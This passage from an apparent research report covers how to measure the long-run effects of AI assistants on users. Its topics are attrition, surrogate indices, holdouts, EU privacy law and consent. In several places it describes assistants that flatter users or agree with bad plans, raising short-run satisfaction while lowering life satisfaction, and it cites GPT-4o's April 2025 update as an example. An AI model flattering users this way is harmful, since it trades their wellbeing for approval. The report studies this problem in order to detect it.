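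The same calculation shows that the follow-up result in the deactivation trial is fragile. Two weeks after the ban, 76% of the two-week group responded, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If scores are normally distributed, trimming the excess respondents from the two-week group turns the loneliness difference of −0.16 SD into a range from about −0.42 to +0.10 SD. Trimming on changes since the first survey would give a narrower range. But the calculation assumes that group assignment affected response in only one direction, which is doubtful here because the $80 bonus probably kept some people in the study while the two-week ban led others to drop out.

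In the French trial, Fréget and colleagues expected to lose 20% of 10,000 people over four weeks. Their main analysis uses only complete cases, and they listed Lee bounds as a check on it. A pilot with 1,000 people had found no link between assignment and dropping out.

### People who never enrol

These calculations include only people who joined a study. People who refuse to join have no starting score to use for weighting or modelling. Their absence limits whom the result describes, but it doesn't bias the comparison between randomised groups.

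The deactivation trial enrolled only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded users who would have wanted more money, and they may be the ones who depend on AI most. The Character.AI panel accepted only people who had used the platform for more than a month and had talked to at least three chatbots, so anyone who left after a bad first week was ineligible.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had to rethink an experiment because of this kind of selection. In early 2025 it randomly assigned whether software developers could use AI on each task, and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. It began a new round in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back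 some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

Holding back tasks can change the result considerably, even when the submitted tasks are randomly assigned. Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, for an average saving of 25%. If she withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the average saving on the tasks she submits falls to 17%.

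The new data suggest that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, but both intervals include zero. METR believes the true saving is probably larger, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the results with assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect and got a speed-up of about 20%. The post presents this estimate as a way to gauge selection, not as a best guess.

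Some losses came after assignment. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. This is differential attrition, which can bias the comparison.

METR could redesign the study by running shorter, more intensive experiments, paying developers more, or setting fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but METR expects it to deter even more developers from taking part and to detect effects less reliably. Researchers who study life satisfaction have to randomise people rather than tasks, because a person does not have a separate level of life satisfaction for each task.

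### What it costs to keep people

The simplest way to reduce attrition is to pay people to answer the follow-up survey. Zhang and colleagues paid $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second. Paying an extra $10 to each of the 20,000 people in the invented trial would cost $200,000 if everyone answered. Researchers should pay both groups equally. If they want to study ordinary use, they should pay for survey answers instead of conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants in their longitudinal study a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions. This suits a test of repeated exposure, but it may also keep people talking to a chatbot they would otherwise have abandoned.

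Short surveys are less burdensome but also less accurate. Suppose 90% of the variation in a full life-satisfaction scale reflects real differences between people, compared with 60% for a single question. A real harm of 0.05 SD would show up as 0.047 SD on the scale and 0.039 SD on the question. Detecting the smaller figure takes 50% more answers, so the single question is worth using only if it raises the response rate by at least half, for example from 60% to 90%.

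Keeping a second way to contact participants takes little effort, and it might have kept much of the Character.AI panel in the study. It would also have required storing phone numbers or email addresses for people who had described their relationships with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues collected no identifying information, in line with Prolific's rules.

Researchers can also choose a random subsample of the people who didn't answer and put most of the effort into finding them. Suppose that in the invented trial they pick 500 non-respondents from each group, phone them repeatedly, offer them more money and reach 70%. Because they picked the 500 at random, the people they reach can represent 70% of everyone who was missing. The effective response rates become 88% in group A and 86.8% in group B. If the observed difference is still −0.05 SD, the Lee bounds narrow from between −0.19 and +0.09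 to between about −0.09 and −0.01, so both bounds are now negative, indicating harm.

Following up 1,000 of the missing people at $100 each would cost $100,000. It would also raise the smallest detectable effect to about 0.08 SD, because a few hundred people in each group would represent thousands. Following up all 8,400 missing people in the same way would lower it to about 0.042 SD but cost $840,000.

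## Predicting long-run effects from short-run measures

Paying people to answer a later survey doesn't shorten the wait for results. A company that waited 26 weeks for the result of every change to its assistant could test very few changes, and it might retire the model before the results arrived. Sigerson and colleagues report that a typical experiment on an online platform lasts between three days and three months, and that platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. At least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer, but platforms usually run a short test and extrapolate.

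To extrapolate, researchers need a surrogate, which is a short-run measure that predicts a long-run effect. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the outcome itself, such as life satisfaction in week 2 instead of week 26. People who run experiments for online platforms call this an autosurrogate.

### The surrogate index

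Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-run measures into a single prediction. Their method uses two datasets. The first contains people's short-run measures and their long-run outcomes, but doesn't have to show who received which treatment. The second comes from a new experiment, in which researchers know each person's treatment and short-run measures but not yet her long-run outcome. Researchers use the first dataset to estimate

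μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

where Y is the long-run outcome, S is the set of short-run measures and X is what researchers knew about a person before the treatment. This function is the surrogate index. They then use it to predict an outcome for everyone in the new experiment, and compare the groups:

predicted effect = average of μ in group B − average of μ in group A

If one short-run measure has a straight-line relationship with the long-run outcome, the predicted long-run effect is the short-run effect multiplied by the slope. With several measures, researchers multiply each short-run effect by its own slope and add up the results.

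Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a programme that helped Californian welfare recipients find work in the 1980s. A randomised trial had followed people for 36 quarters, or nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict this effect from Riverside's early data, without using the later results, through an index fitted to 13,725 people in three other places. The table compares the index's predictions with those of a simpler method, which assumes that the early effect on employment will last.

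| Quarters of data used | Early effect on employment (points) | Prediction from the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result, while the early effect alone was almost twice that result. But researchers who had only the early data wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Predicting average employment over nine years was also easier than predicting regret from a thumbs-up, because the surrogates included employment in the first six quarters, which makes up a sixth of the nine-year average.

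### What has to be true

One of the method's three assumptions is that no unmeasured factor affects both which treatment people in the new experiment receive and their outcomes. Random assignment satisfies this assumption.

Another assumption, called surrogacy, is that the treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measures. Among people with the same short-run measures and background, knowing who received the treatment should then not help researchers predict the long-run outcome.

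Suppose the developer in the invented trial measures users' satisfaction with their conversations in the first week. Version B raises it by 0.10 SD. In past data, users who were one SD more satisfied in week 1 rated their lives 0.3 SD higher in week 26. But B also agrees with bad plans and takes up evenings that users would have spent with friends. Together, these lower life satisfaction by 0.08 SD without changing first-week ratings.

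predicted effect = 0.3 × 0.10 = +0.03 SD

true effect = 0.03 − 0.08 = −0.05 SD

The index predicts a benefit from the harmful version, and the prediction looks precise. With 10,000 people per group, the standard error of the effect on first-week satisfaction is 0.014 SD. Multiplying by 0.3 gives a standard error of 0.004 SD for the prediction, so its 95% interval runs from about +0.02 to +0.04 SD. Recruiting more people would narrow this interval without correcting the prediction. Sigerson and colleagues warn that such intervals are often much narrower than those from measuring the long-run outcome directly, and don't account for any error in the assumptions.

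Adding measures can improve the prediction. If the developer also asks in week 4 how many evenings users spent with friends, and half of the hidden harm occurs through changes in that number, the prediction becomes 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01 SD. This has the right sign but is a fifth of the true size.

Researchers can also report how much an unmeasured path could change the result. Athey and colleagues derive a range for the true effect, given a limit on the size of that path. In the invented trial, where assignment is fifty-fifty and B changes the surrogate only slightly, the range is roughly the prediction plus or minus that limit. If an unmeasured path could shift the outcome by more than 0.03 SD, researchers therefore can't tell from the index whether B is good or bad for people. In the GAIN data, with six quarters of surrogates and without assuming surrogacy, the range ran from −18.6 to +12.4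 percentage points.

Surrogacy can fail even if a treatment affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measure. For example, cheerful people may give higher ratings both to replies and to their own lives. Suppose life satisfaction is 0.3 SD higher for each SD of first-week satisfaction, but cheerfulness accounts for 0.2 of that slope. Raising first-week satisfaction by 0.10 SD would then raise life satisfaction by 0.01 SD rather than the predicted 0.03 SD. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the surrogate index for data with such unmeasured confounding.

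In extreme cases, a change can raise the surrogate but lower the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that makes loyal subscribers much more active but those close to cancelling slightly less active. Average activity rises, but more people cancel. An assistant could similarly delight users who are already content while putting off a few who badly need help.

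The last assumption, comparability, is that the short-run measures predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the old data. Athey and colleagues describe a shop that learns from informative advertisements that people who click tend to buy. If the shop then runs a clickbait advertisement, clicks rise but interest in the product doesn't. Thumbs-up ratings could similarly stop predicting the long-run outcome once a company trains its model to get them. The assumption failed a direct test in the GAIN data, where the employment rate in Riverside was about one percentage point lower than among people elsewhere with similar early records. The prediction was still close, so a failed test doesn't always make an index useless.

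### How often the sign changes

Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run, and suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. The paper also quotes researchers at Microsoft who could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. That criterion could miss small effects that reverse without being significant at either time.

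The largest comparison comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares launch decisions based on an index built from 14 days of data with those based on the measured average over 63 days. Across 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms, the decisions matched about 95% of the time. Using the index would never have led to the launch of a version that was significantly worse in the 63-day data.

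The 95% agreement overstates how well the index predicts the 63-day result, because most versions made no clear difference. Of the versions that the index would have launched, 79% also passed at 63 days, and these made up 65% of all the versions that passed. Together, the three figures imply that only about one version in ten passed, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day result about 90% of the time. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days that the index used.

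Netflix could still gain from deciding early. It would need about 53% more experiments to find as many good changes with the index, but two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many experiments. In this calculation, a missed improvement is only a delay, because another experiment can make up for it. A bad change to an assistant, however, may harm its users in ways that no later experiment can undo.

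The exceptions in the workshop paper share a pattern. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) also describes the best-known case, in which Facebook removed some quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users. The most important signals had been limiting clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, though neither paper gives the size of the fall.

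| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes quality signals | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
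| Bing makes search results less relevant | People work harder to refine their searches | People return less often |

In each case, something that held people's attention in the short run made the product less worth returning to. Flattery from an assistant could plausibly work the same way. The users who liked OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o resemble Facebook's users after one month, but nobody knows how the GPT‑4o users would have felt after two years.

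Effects can also keep their sign but change greatly in size. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and a year.

### Noise that looks like a relationship

A company with many past experiments can estimate the slope from them instead of from differences between users. It plots each experiment's long-run effect against its short-run effect and fits a line. This avoids some of the confounding between users but introduces a subtler error.

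Both effects come from the same people. If chance puts slightly more cheerful people in group B, their ratings will be higher in week 1 and their life satisfaction will be higher in week 26, even if B is identical to A. Over many such experiments, the two estimates will rise and fall together although no version has done anything. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, separate the two sources:

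covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of chance errors

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and dividing it by the variance of the short-run effects gives the slope of the line.

Suppose the developer runs hundreds of experiments with 10,000 people per group, and that first-week satisfaction and later life satisfaction correlate at 0.3 among users. The chance errors in the short-run effects then have a variance of 2/10,000 = 0.0002, and their covariance with the errors in the long-run effects is 0.3 × 0.0002 = 0.00006. If no version has any effect, the fitted slope will be 0.00006 ÷ 0.0002 = 0.3.

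Now suppose the versions do differ, with true short-run effects that vary by 0.02 SD, and that versions people like more are worse for them, with a true slope of −0.1. The true covariance is −0.1 × 0.02² = −0.00004. Adding the chance errors gives

fitted slope = (−0.00004 + 0.00006) ÷ (0.0004 + 0.0002) ≈ +0.03

The developer would conclude that pleasing users is slightly good for them. Bibaut and colleagues show that running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove this bias. Larger experiments shrink it. With 100,000 people per group, the fitted slope would be about −0.08.

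Another solution is to randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves, and estimate the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other. The two halves have the same true effects, but the chance errors in their estimates are independent. Each estimate is less precise because it uses half as many people.

Removing the shared noise can also make the ranking of short-run measures less accurate. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, studied 262 experiments at Zalando, an online retailer, to find which of 69 short-run measures best tracked a slower measure the company cared about. Measures that were closely related to the slower measure among customers also tended to track it across experiments. The shared noise reflects the relationship among customers, so it helped rank the candidates correctly.

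Provenzano uses two candidate measures to illustrate the problem. Measure A has a true covariance of 1.0 with the slow outcome, and measure B has 0.8. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A and 0.4 to B, so the observed values are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the correct values but narrows the gap between them from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same. Telling the two apart as reliably as before would take sixteen times as many experiments.

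This argument works only if relationships found across people also hold for changes to the product. They may not hold for flattery, since people who enjoy their conversations may have better lives in general, while changes that make conversations more enjoyable may make their lives worse. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that when the two relationships differ, the uncorrected method can rank a bad measure above a good one because the bad one shares more noise with the outcome. Developers of assistants would therefore be wise to test whether they differ before relying on the noise.

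### Can assistants use these methods?

Sigerson and colleagues suggest that changes to a language model or its system prompt may pose a similar prediction problem. But the evidence that short-run results predict long-run ones well concerns activity, retention and revenue. Such outcomes are easy to measure early, because someone's viewing in the first two weeks is part of her viewing over two months. Regret about a resignation can't be measured before the person resigns. The workshop's experts listed rare, one-time events, such as booking a trip, among the cases where autosurrogates can work badly, and people leave jobs even less often than they book trips.

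Researchers can measure life satisfaction and belief accuracy early, but the early value may not last. In Levitt's coin-toss study, an autosurrogate (an early measurement of the outcome itself) taken at two months would have missed the benefit found at six months. In the UK advice trial, one taken straight after the conversation would have exaggerated the harm.

Companies also lack the past experiments they would need to predict long-run effects better. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to what platforms show people seldom shift satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. To learn an index of short-run measures from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long-run experiments as the index has measures, and in practice many more.

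Another difficulty is that a permanent change to a model continues to affect users after researchers have taken their short-run measure, whereas GAIN provided most of its services near the start. The effects of using B in weeks 3 to 26 can't have come through anything a questionnaire measured in week 2.

One way round this is to assume that each week's change follows the same rule. Suppose 90% of B's harm carries over from one week to the next, and each new week of use adds 0.005 SD. The harm is then 0.0095 SD after two weeks and about 0.047 SD after 26. Researchers who could estimate the rule precisely in the first two weeks could project it forward. But the invented trial has a standard error of 0.014 SD, larger than the whole two-week effect, and the projection would fail if users grew tired of the assistant or came to depend on it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang,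 Wang and colleagues, 2023) develops a surrogate method for treatments that continue, and reports that it did better than existing methods in two experiments on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media service, each with more than a million users.

Even so, a company that refuses to use an imperfect index will probably decide from thumbs-up ratings rather than wait for a better answer. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing which customers should receive a treatment to raise revenue over 18 months. Choosing directly by revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. Once the first month had passed, estimates of the treatment's effect from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. Sigerson and colleagues add that decisions based on the index were similar to those based on the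 true outcome, but that the test comparing them had little power.

An index can get the size of every effect wrong and still improve decisions if it usually gets the sign right. Suppose a developer tests 100 changes, half of which would raise life satisfaction by 0.02 SD and half of which would lower it by the same amount, and that the effects add up. Launching all 100 would have no net effect. If the developer launches only the changes that the index predicts will help, and the index gets the sign right 70% of the time, it will launch 35 good changes and 15 bad ones, for a total gain of 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 SD.

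That gain depends on the mistakes being ordinary ones. If the 15 bad changes get through because they flatter people, and each costs 0.05 SD, the total becomes 35 × 0.02 − 15 × 0.05 = −0.05 SD, and the developer would have done better to launch nothing. This case is more worrying for assistants, because a company that selects changes by their effect on a surrogate will favour those that raise it without helping users. A short-run index is a reasonable way to choose between two ways of formatting an answer, but a poor way to decide how warm or agreeable a model should be.

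### What a long holdout adds and costs

Teams can compare the prediction with the actual outcome by running a holdout, in which a random group of users stays on A after B launches. Cunningham and colleagues describe holdouts of 6 to 12 months, which teams use to measure their progress. The workshop's experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether an index is reliable.

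A holdout can be much smaller than half of the users. Since everyone else gets B anyway, the company can survey many more of them at little cost. With 100,000 answers from users of B, it needs only about 5,200 from the holdout to detect a difference of 0.04 SD, compared with 10,000 from each group when the groups are equal. If the holdout then showed that B's effect was −0.05 SD, the 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to −0.02 SD, which would rule out the +0.03 SD that the index predicted.

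The company has to keep an old model running, maintain two versions of its product and withhold improvements from the holdout group. If it keeps improving B, the holdout measures the effect of a series of versions, as in any trial that spans several updates.

If B is harmful, a holdout that begins at launch will show this only after nearly everyone has used B for 26 weeks. Running the long experiment before launch would protect these users, but if B is better, it would deny them the benefits for half a year. The delay is easier to justify for a change to a model's personality or memory than for one that speeds up its replies.

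An index that performs well in a few long holdouts may still fail for other changes. Companies tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, and to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. The workshop's experts thought that an index learned from experiments on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on ranking. Similarly, an index that works for changes to an assistant's search tool may be a poor guide to the effects of changing how it gives personal advice.

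Facebook's holdout detected the loss of activity after two years because the company was already recording activity. It would not have detected regret or false beliefs. To measure those, a developer of assistants would have to ask both groups about their lives and, until the answers came in, keep a record of which version each person had used.

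## Consent, retention and law: when users may be followed over time

Following someone for 26 weeks requires a persistent identifier, a stored history, a link between that history and the later outcome, and a way to contact the person again, none of which is needed for a thumbs-up rating.

| What researchers need | What it does in the invented trial | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifier, such as an account number | Shows that the person answering in week 26 is the one who joined in week 0 | A user who opens a new account looks like one person leaving and another arriving |
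| Stored history | Records which version she had each week, and perhaps what she discussed | Nobody can tell whether she stayed on B or received an update |
| Link to the outcome | Joins her version to her questionnaire answers | The researchers have 20,000 answers and no groups to compare |
| Way to contact her | Delivers the questionnaire | Only people who still use the assistant can answer |

Record linkage is the joining of data about the same person from different sources or dates, and mistakes in it can make effects harder to detect. Suppose the developer attaches 10% of the questionnaires to the wrong accounts at random. Those answers are unrelated to the version on record, so on average they show no difference between A and B. The harm of 0.05 SD then appears as 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 SD, and the chance of detecting it falls from 94% to about 89%.

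Better linkage makes a study more accurate, but it also creates a more revealing record of each person.

### What a history reveals

Mitchell and colleagues point out that ten mentions of low mood in one conversation are less worrying than ten spread over ten weeks. To tell these cases apart, a company has to know when each message was sent and that the same person sent them all.

Suppose a user who is basically fine has a 20% chance of mentioning low mood in a given week, and the weeks are independent. The chance that she mentions it ten weeks in a row is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Ten mentions in a single conversation are much weaker evidence that something is wrong, because one bad day could explain them all.

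If the company deletes conversations after four weeks, it can see at most four weekly mentions in a row, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. Among a million users who are fine, about 1,600 would show that pattern by chance in any four-week window, compared with an expected 0.1 for the ten-week pattern. Both patterns would be more common in practice, because a bad patch can last a month and so weeks are not independent. But the company could still distinguish a bad patch from a long decline much better with the longer record.

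Users can also leave gaps in the history if they can delete conversations or hold them in a temporary mode that saves nothing. They will probably do this with their most painful conversations, so the data are missing not at random. A log with ten weeks of recipes and no mention of low mood could belong to someone who is well or to someone who deletes every conversation about how she feels.

A court can order a company to preserve records as evidence in a lawsuit, so the company may have to keep a conversation even after the user deletes it. Such an order would not make it acceptable to use the conversation for research, and a study that used it would override the user's clear choice to delete it.

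### Why removing names is not enough

Re-identification means working out whose data a record contains after someone has removed the name. Free text makes this easier because people describe themselves in it.

Imagine a town of 100,000 adults. In January a user mentions that she is a physiotherapist, in March that she has just resigned, and in May that she has twins. If one adult in 500 is a physiotherapist, one in 50 has recently resigned and one in 40 has twins, then each detail alone fits at least 200 people. If the details are unrelated, the number of people who fit all three by chance is

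100,000 × 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 0.1

The record therefore almost certainly matches only one person. A former colleague who knew these three facts could recognise her and then read everything else she had told the assistant. This is possible because the company stored her conversations under a common identifier, which the long-run study needs. Without it, each of the three conversations would have matched hundreds or thousands of people.

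Language models can go through large archives of conversations with little human effort, so a company can no longer assume that a record is safe because nobody has time to read it. The disempowerment study of Claude users shows that models can sort millions of personal conversations, but it doesn't show that they can identify the people who wrote them.

### What EU data-protection law allows

The EU's main law on personal data is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 5 sets two limits that matter for a long study. Under purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under storage limitation, it may keep the data in identifiable form only for as long as those purposes require.

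Both rules are less strict for research. Reusing data for scientific research does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, and an organisation may store data for longer if it will process them solely for research, archiving in the public interest or statistics. It must have the safeguards required by Article 89(1), which must keep the data to a minimum and can include pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The UK's version of the GDPR also has special provisions for research on both points, according to the UK regulator ICO's *Principles and grounds for processing*.

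The word "solely" could prevent an AI company from using the research exception. If the developer in the invented trial keeps everyone's conversations for 26 weeks to study life satisfaction, but also uses them to train its next model, research is no longer the only purpose and the exception does not cover the extra storage. Guidelines from PANELFIT, a European project on research and data protection, suggest that lawmakers wanted to stop organisations from using research as a pretext for keeping data for private purposes. The guidelines also say that storing data is itself a form of processing, so it needs its own legal basis.

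Research does not justify keeping data forever, either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, considers indefinite retention an abuse of the privileges given to research, according to the University of Tartu. Ireland's Data Protection Commission states in *Principles of Data Protection* that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve its purpose by other means, and should limit storage to a strict minimum.

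For the invented trial, this probably means keeping the link between versions and answers until the researchers have analysed and checked the week-26 results, and then destroying it. If they only want to know how often people mention low mood, they could store a weekly count and delete the text. The count would be less revealing, but it would also limit what they could investigate later. For example, if B turned out to be harmful and someone suspected flattery, nobody could count the flattering replies.

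Health data have extra protection. Article 9, in the wording quoted by Istanbul Bilgi University (2021), puts health data in the same category as data about political opinions and religious beliefs. Organisations may process such data only if a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the research clauses in Article 5 do not remove that requirement. A depression questionnaire contains health data. An AI company also receives health data without asking for them. For example, users who want help with a resignation may explain that they have stopped sleeping or started taking antidepressants.

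### What may change

Whether a company's own trial counts as "scientific research" is an open question. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, notes that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions. The European Commission proposed a definition in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. Member state governments agreed their own position in October 2026. It includes a definition based on principles and exempts research from certain obligations, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

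The legal definition of research could decide which long-run studies of assistants get special treatment. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published in late November 2026, argues for defining research by its methods, with requirements for transparency, openness and independence, rather than by what it may contribute to innovation. A holdout study whose results the company never publishes might not qualify under that definition. A looser one could cover almost any product experiment, including one meant only to increase use.

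Under the governments' position, the package would also add a new Article 25a to clarify when pseudonymised data are personal data. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the same data may be personal for one organisation and not for another that has no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. In the invented trial, the developer can connect each code to an account, so the data would remain personal for the developer. A university that received only codes, versions and questionnaire scores might be outside the GDPR.

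The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the privacy group noyb's objection that user IDs and other pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the law, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data were personal. The Brussels Times reports that the definition of personal data would stay as it is. Both accounts can be right if the same data can count as personal for one holder but not for another. For conversations, this would also depend on the recipient's tools. A file of chats that a university could not connect to anyone today might become personal data once software could do so.

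According to noyb, another provision, Article 88bis, would make it generally lawful to process personal data for AI without consent, including chats that people typed years ago. None of this is law yet. At the end of November, the governments and the European Parliament had not yet begun negotiations.

### Researchers' access to company data

Most long-run records of assistant use belong to companies, and until recently outside researchers could only ask for them. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, gives researchers a right to some data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

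Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the relevant text, Article 40. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which can require the company to share non-public data. They must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest, disclose their funding, be able to protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. They must also show that the data and time period they request are necessary and proportionate. A researcher requesting two years of conversations would therefore have to explain why six months would not be enough.

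The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU or judge what companies do about them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) lists serious harm to physical and mental well-being among these risks, so an assistant's effect on loneliness or depression could plausibly qualify.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI assistant to come under the rules for such services. The duties apply from January 2027. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT may answer a question such as whether to leave a job without searching.

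Lawyers and journalists disagree about whether ChatGPT's designation as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act covers ordinary conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes the designation to cover the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the question is open. The law requires companies to assess risks from a service and its "related systems", and they see a case for counting the chat function as one of these.

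A dispute over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, depends on the same phrase. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, yet none of X's three annual risk reports mentions it. OpenAI could similarly leave ordinary conversations out of its risk assessment until a regulator objects.

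Even a broad reading of Article 40 would leave gaps for long-run research. The article gives access to data that a company holds, and a company can ask to change a request if it does not have the data. The regulator has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to decide whether to send a request, and it can extend that deadline. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and the regulator takes the full 16 weeks, every conversation the company held when the researcher applied would be gone before the request arrived.

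The stored data would not include life satisfaction in week 26 either, unless the company had asked about it. Article 40 gives researchers no power to assign users to versions or to make a company send a questionnaire. They could recruit volunteers, survey them, and ask the regulator for access to their records. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency expects researchers to be able to combine a company's data with data from elsewhere. Researchers may have to do this inside a secure system that they cannot copy data out of, which would protect the volunteers but slow down the linking.

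Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler route, without the full vetting, to data that is publicly visible on a service. This works for public posts but is of little use for private conversations. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access even to public data.

### Is consent to use an assistant consent to be studied?

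Suppose the developer wants to follow all its users for 26 weeks, not only the 20,000 who agreed to take part. The law would restrict this, and people also disagree about whether it would be ethical.

The argument against treating acceptance of the terms of service as consent to be studied is that people confide in an assistant to get help, and consent to anything else requires that they understand it and can refuse. Someone who clicks through the terms on the night she is thinking of resigning probably hasn't read about a long-term study. If the only way to refuse is to stop using the assistant, she has to give up the help she came for.

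The opposing argument is that a company that gives personal advice to millions of people ought to find out whether the advice harms them. Some harms are so small or so slow that only a long comparison of large groups will reveal them. If the company follows only volunteers, it may miss harm to everyone else. On this view, a company that doesn't check also wrongs its users, because it keeps exposing them to a risk it could have discovered.

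The two arguments are mostly compatible. The duty to look for harm and the duty to ask permission conflict only if volunteers are too few or too unusual to reveal the harm. Whether they are is partly an empirical question, and a company that skips consent should at least have to show that a study of volunteers would miss the harm.

Supporters of measuring without consent also point out that companies already assign people to different versions in ordinary A/B tests, usually without asking. If companies need permission only to follow people afterwards, users will still be exposed to untested changes, but the company won't learn what happened to them. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it could equally be a reason to ask permission for the A/B test. Following people also creates a record that could leak or be used for another purpose. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI has announced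 advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, and a six-month history of someone's worries could be as useful to an advertiser as to a researcher.

For consent, how researchers measure the outcome matters more than the general principle. Users who receive a questionnaire about life satisfaction can ignore it. Consent is a harder question when a company never contacts users and has a model infer their state of mind from what they type. But Mitchell and colleagues regard such inferences as weak approximations, so there is less reason to make them without consent.

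### Consent that can change

People who agree to a study can't know what they will later tell the assistant. A user who mostly asks for recipes when she joins in January may be asking about her divorce by April. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long studies should replace the single consent form with dynamic consent, which lets people change what they share during the study.

Letting users withdraw consent respects what they want, but it can damage the comparison if one permission covers everything. Suppose 5% of group A and 9% of group B withdraw, perhaps because B draws people into conversations they would rather keep private, and everyone else answers in week 26. If the remaining users still show a difference of −0.05 SD, the Lee bounds run from about −0.14 to +0.04 SD, so the researchers can't rule out that B is good for people. If the earlier answers of those who withdraw are also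 deleted, the researchers lose the data they would have used to correct for the withdrawals.

The developer could avoid much of this by asking separately for permission to read conversations, record hours of use, link records to questionnaires, and contact users again. A user who no longer wants anyone to read her conversations could then withdraw that permission and still answer the questionnaire in week 26. Her withdrawal would not affect the main comparison, which needs only her assigned version and her answers.

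### When only willing people take part

Asking for consent protects people who refuse, but their absence from the study can make a harmful product look safe. Suppose 20% of an assistant's users are lonely, and version B lowers their life satisfaction by 0.25 SD but doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect across all users is 0.2 × (−0.25) = −0.05 SD. If all the lonely users refused, the expected effect among the remaining users would be zero.

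If 20% of the lonely users agree to join the trial, compared with 60% of the rest, lonely people make up 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.48) = 7.7% of the volunteers. The average effect among volunteers is then −0.019 SD. A trial with 20,000 volunteers has about a 27% chance of detecting that effect, even though random assignment has worked perfectly and B does as much harm as before.

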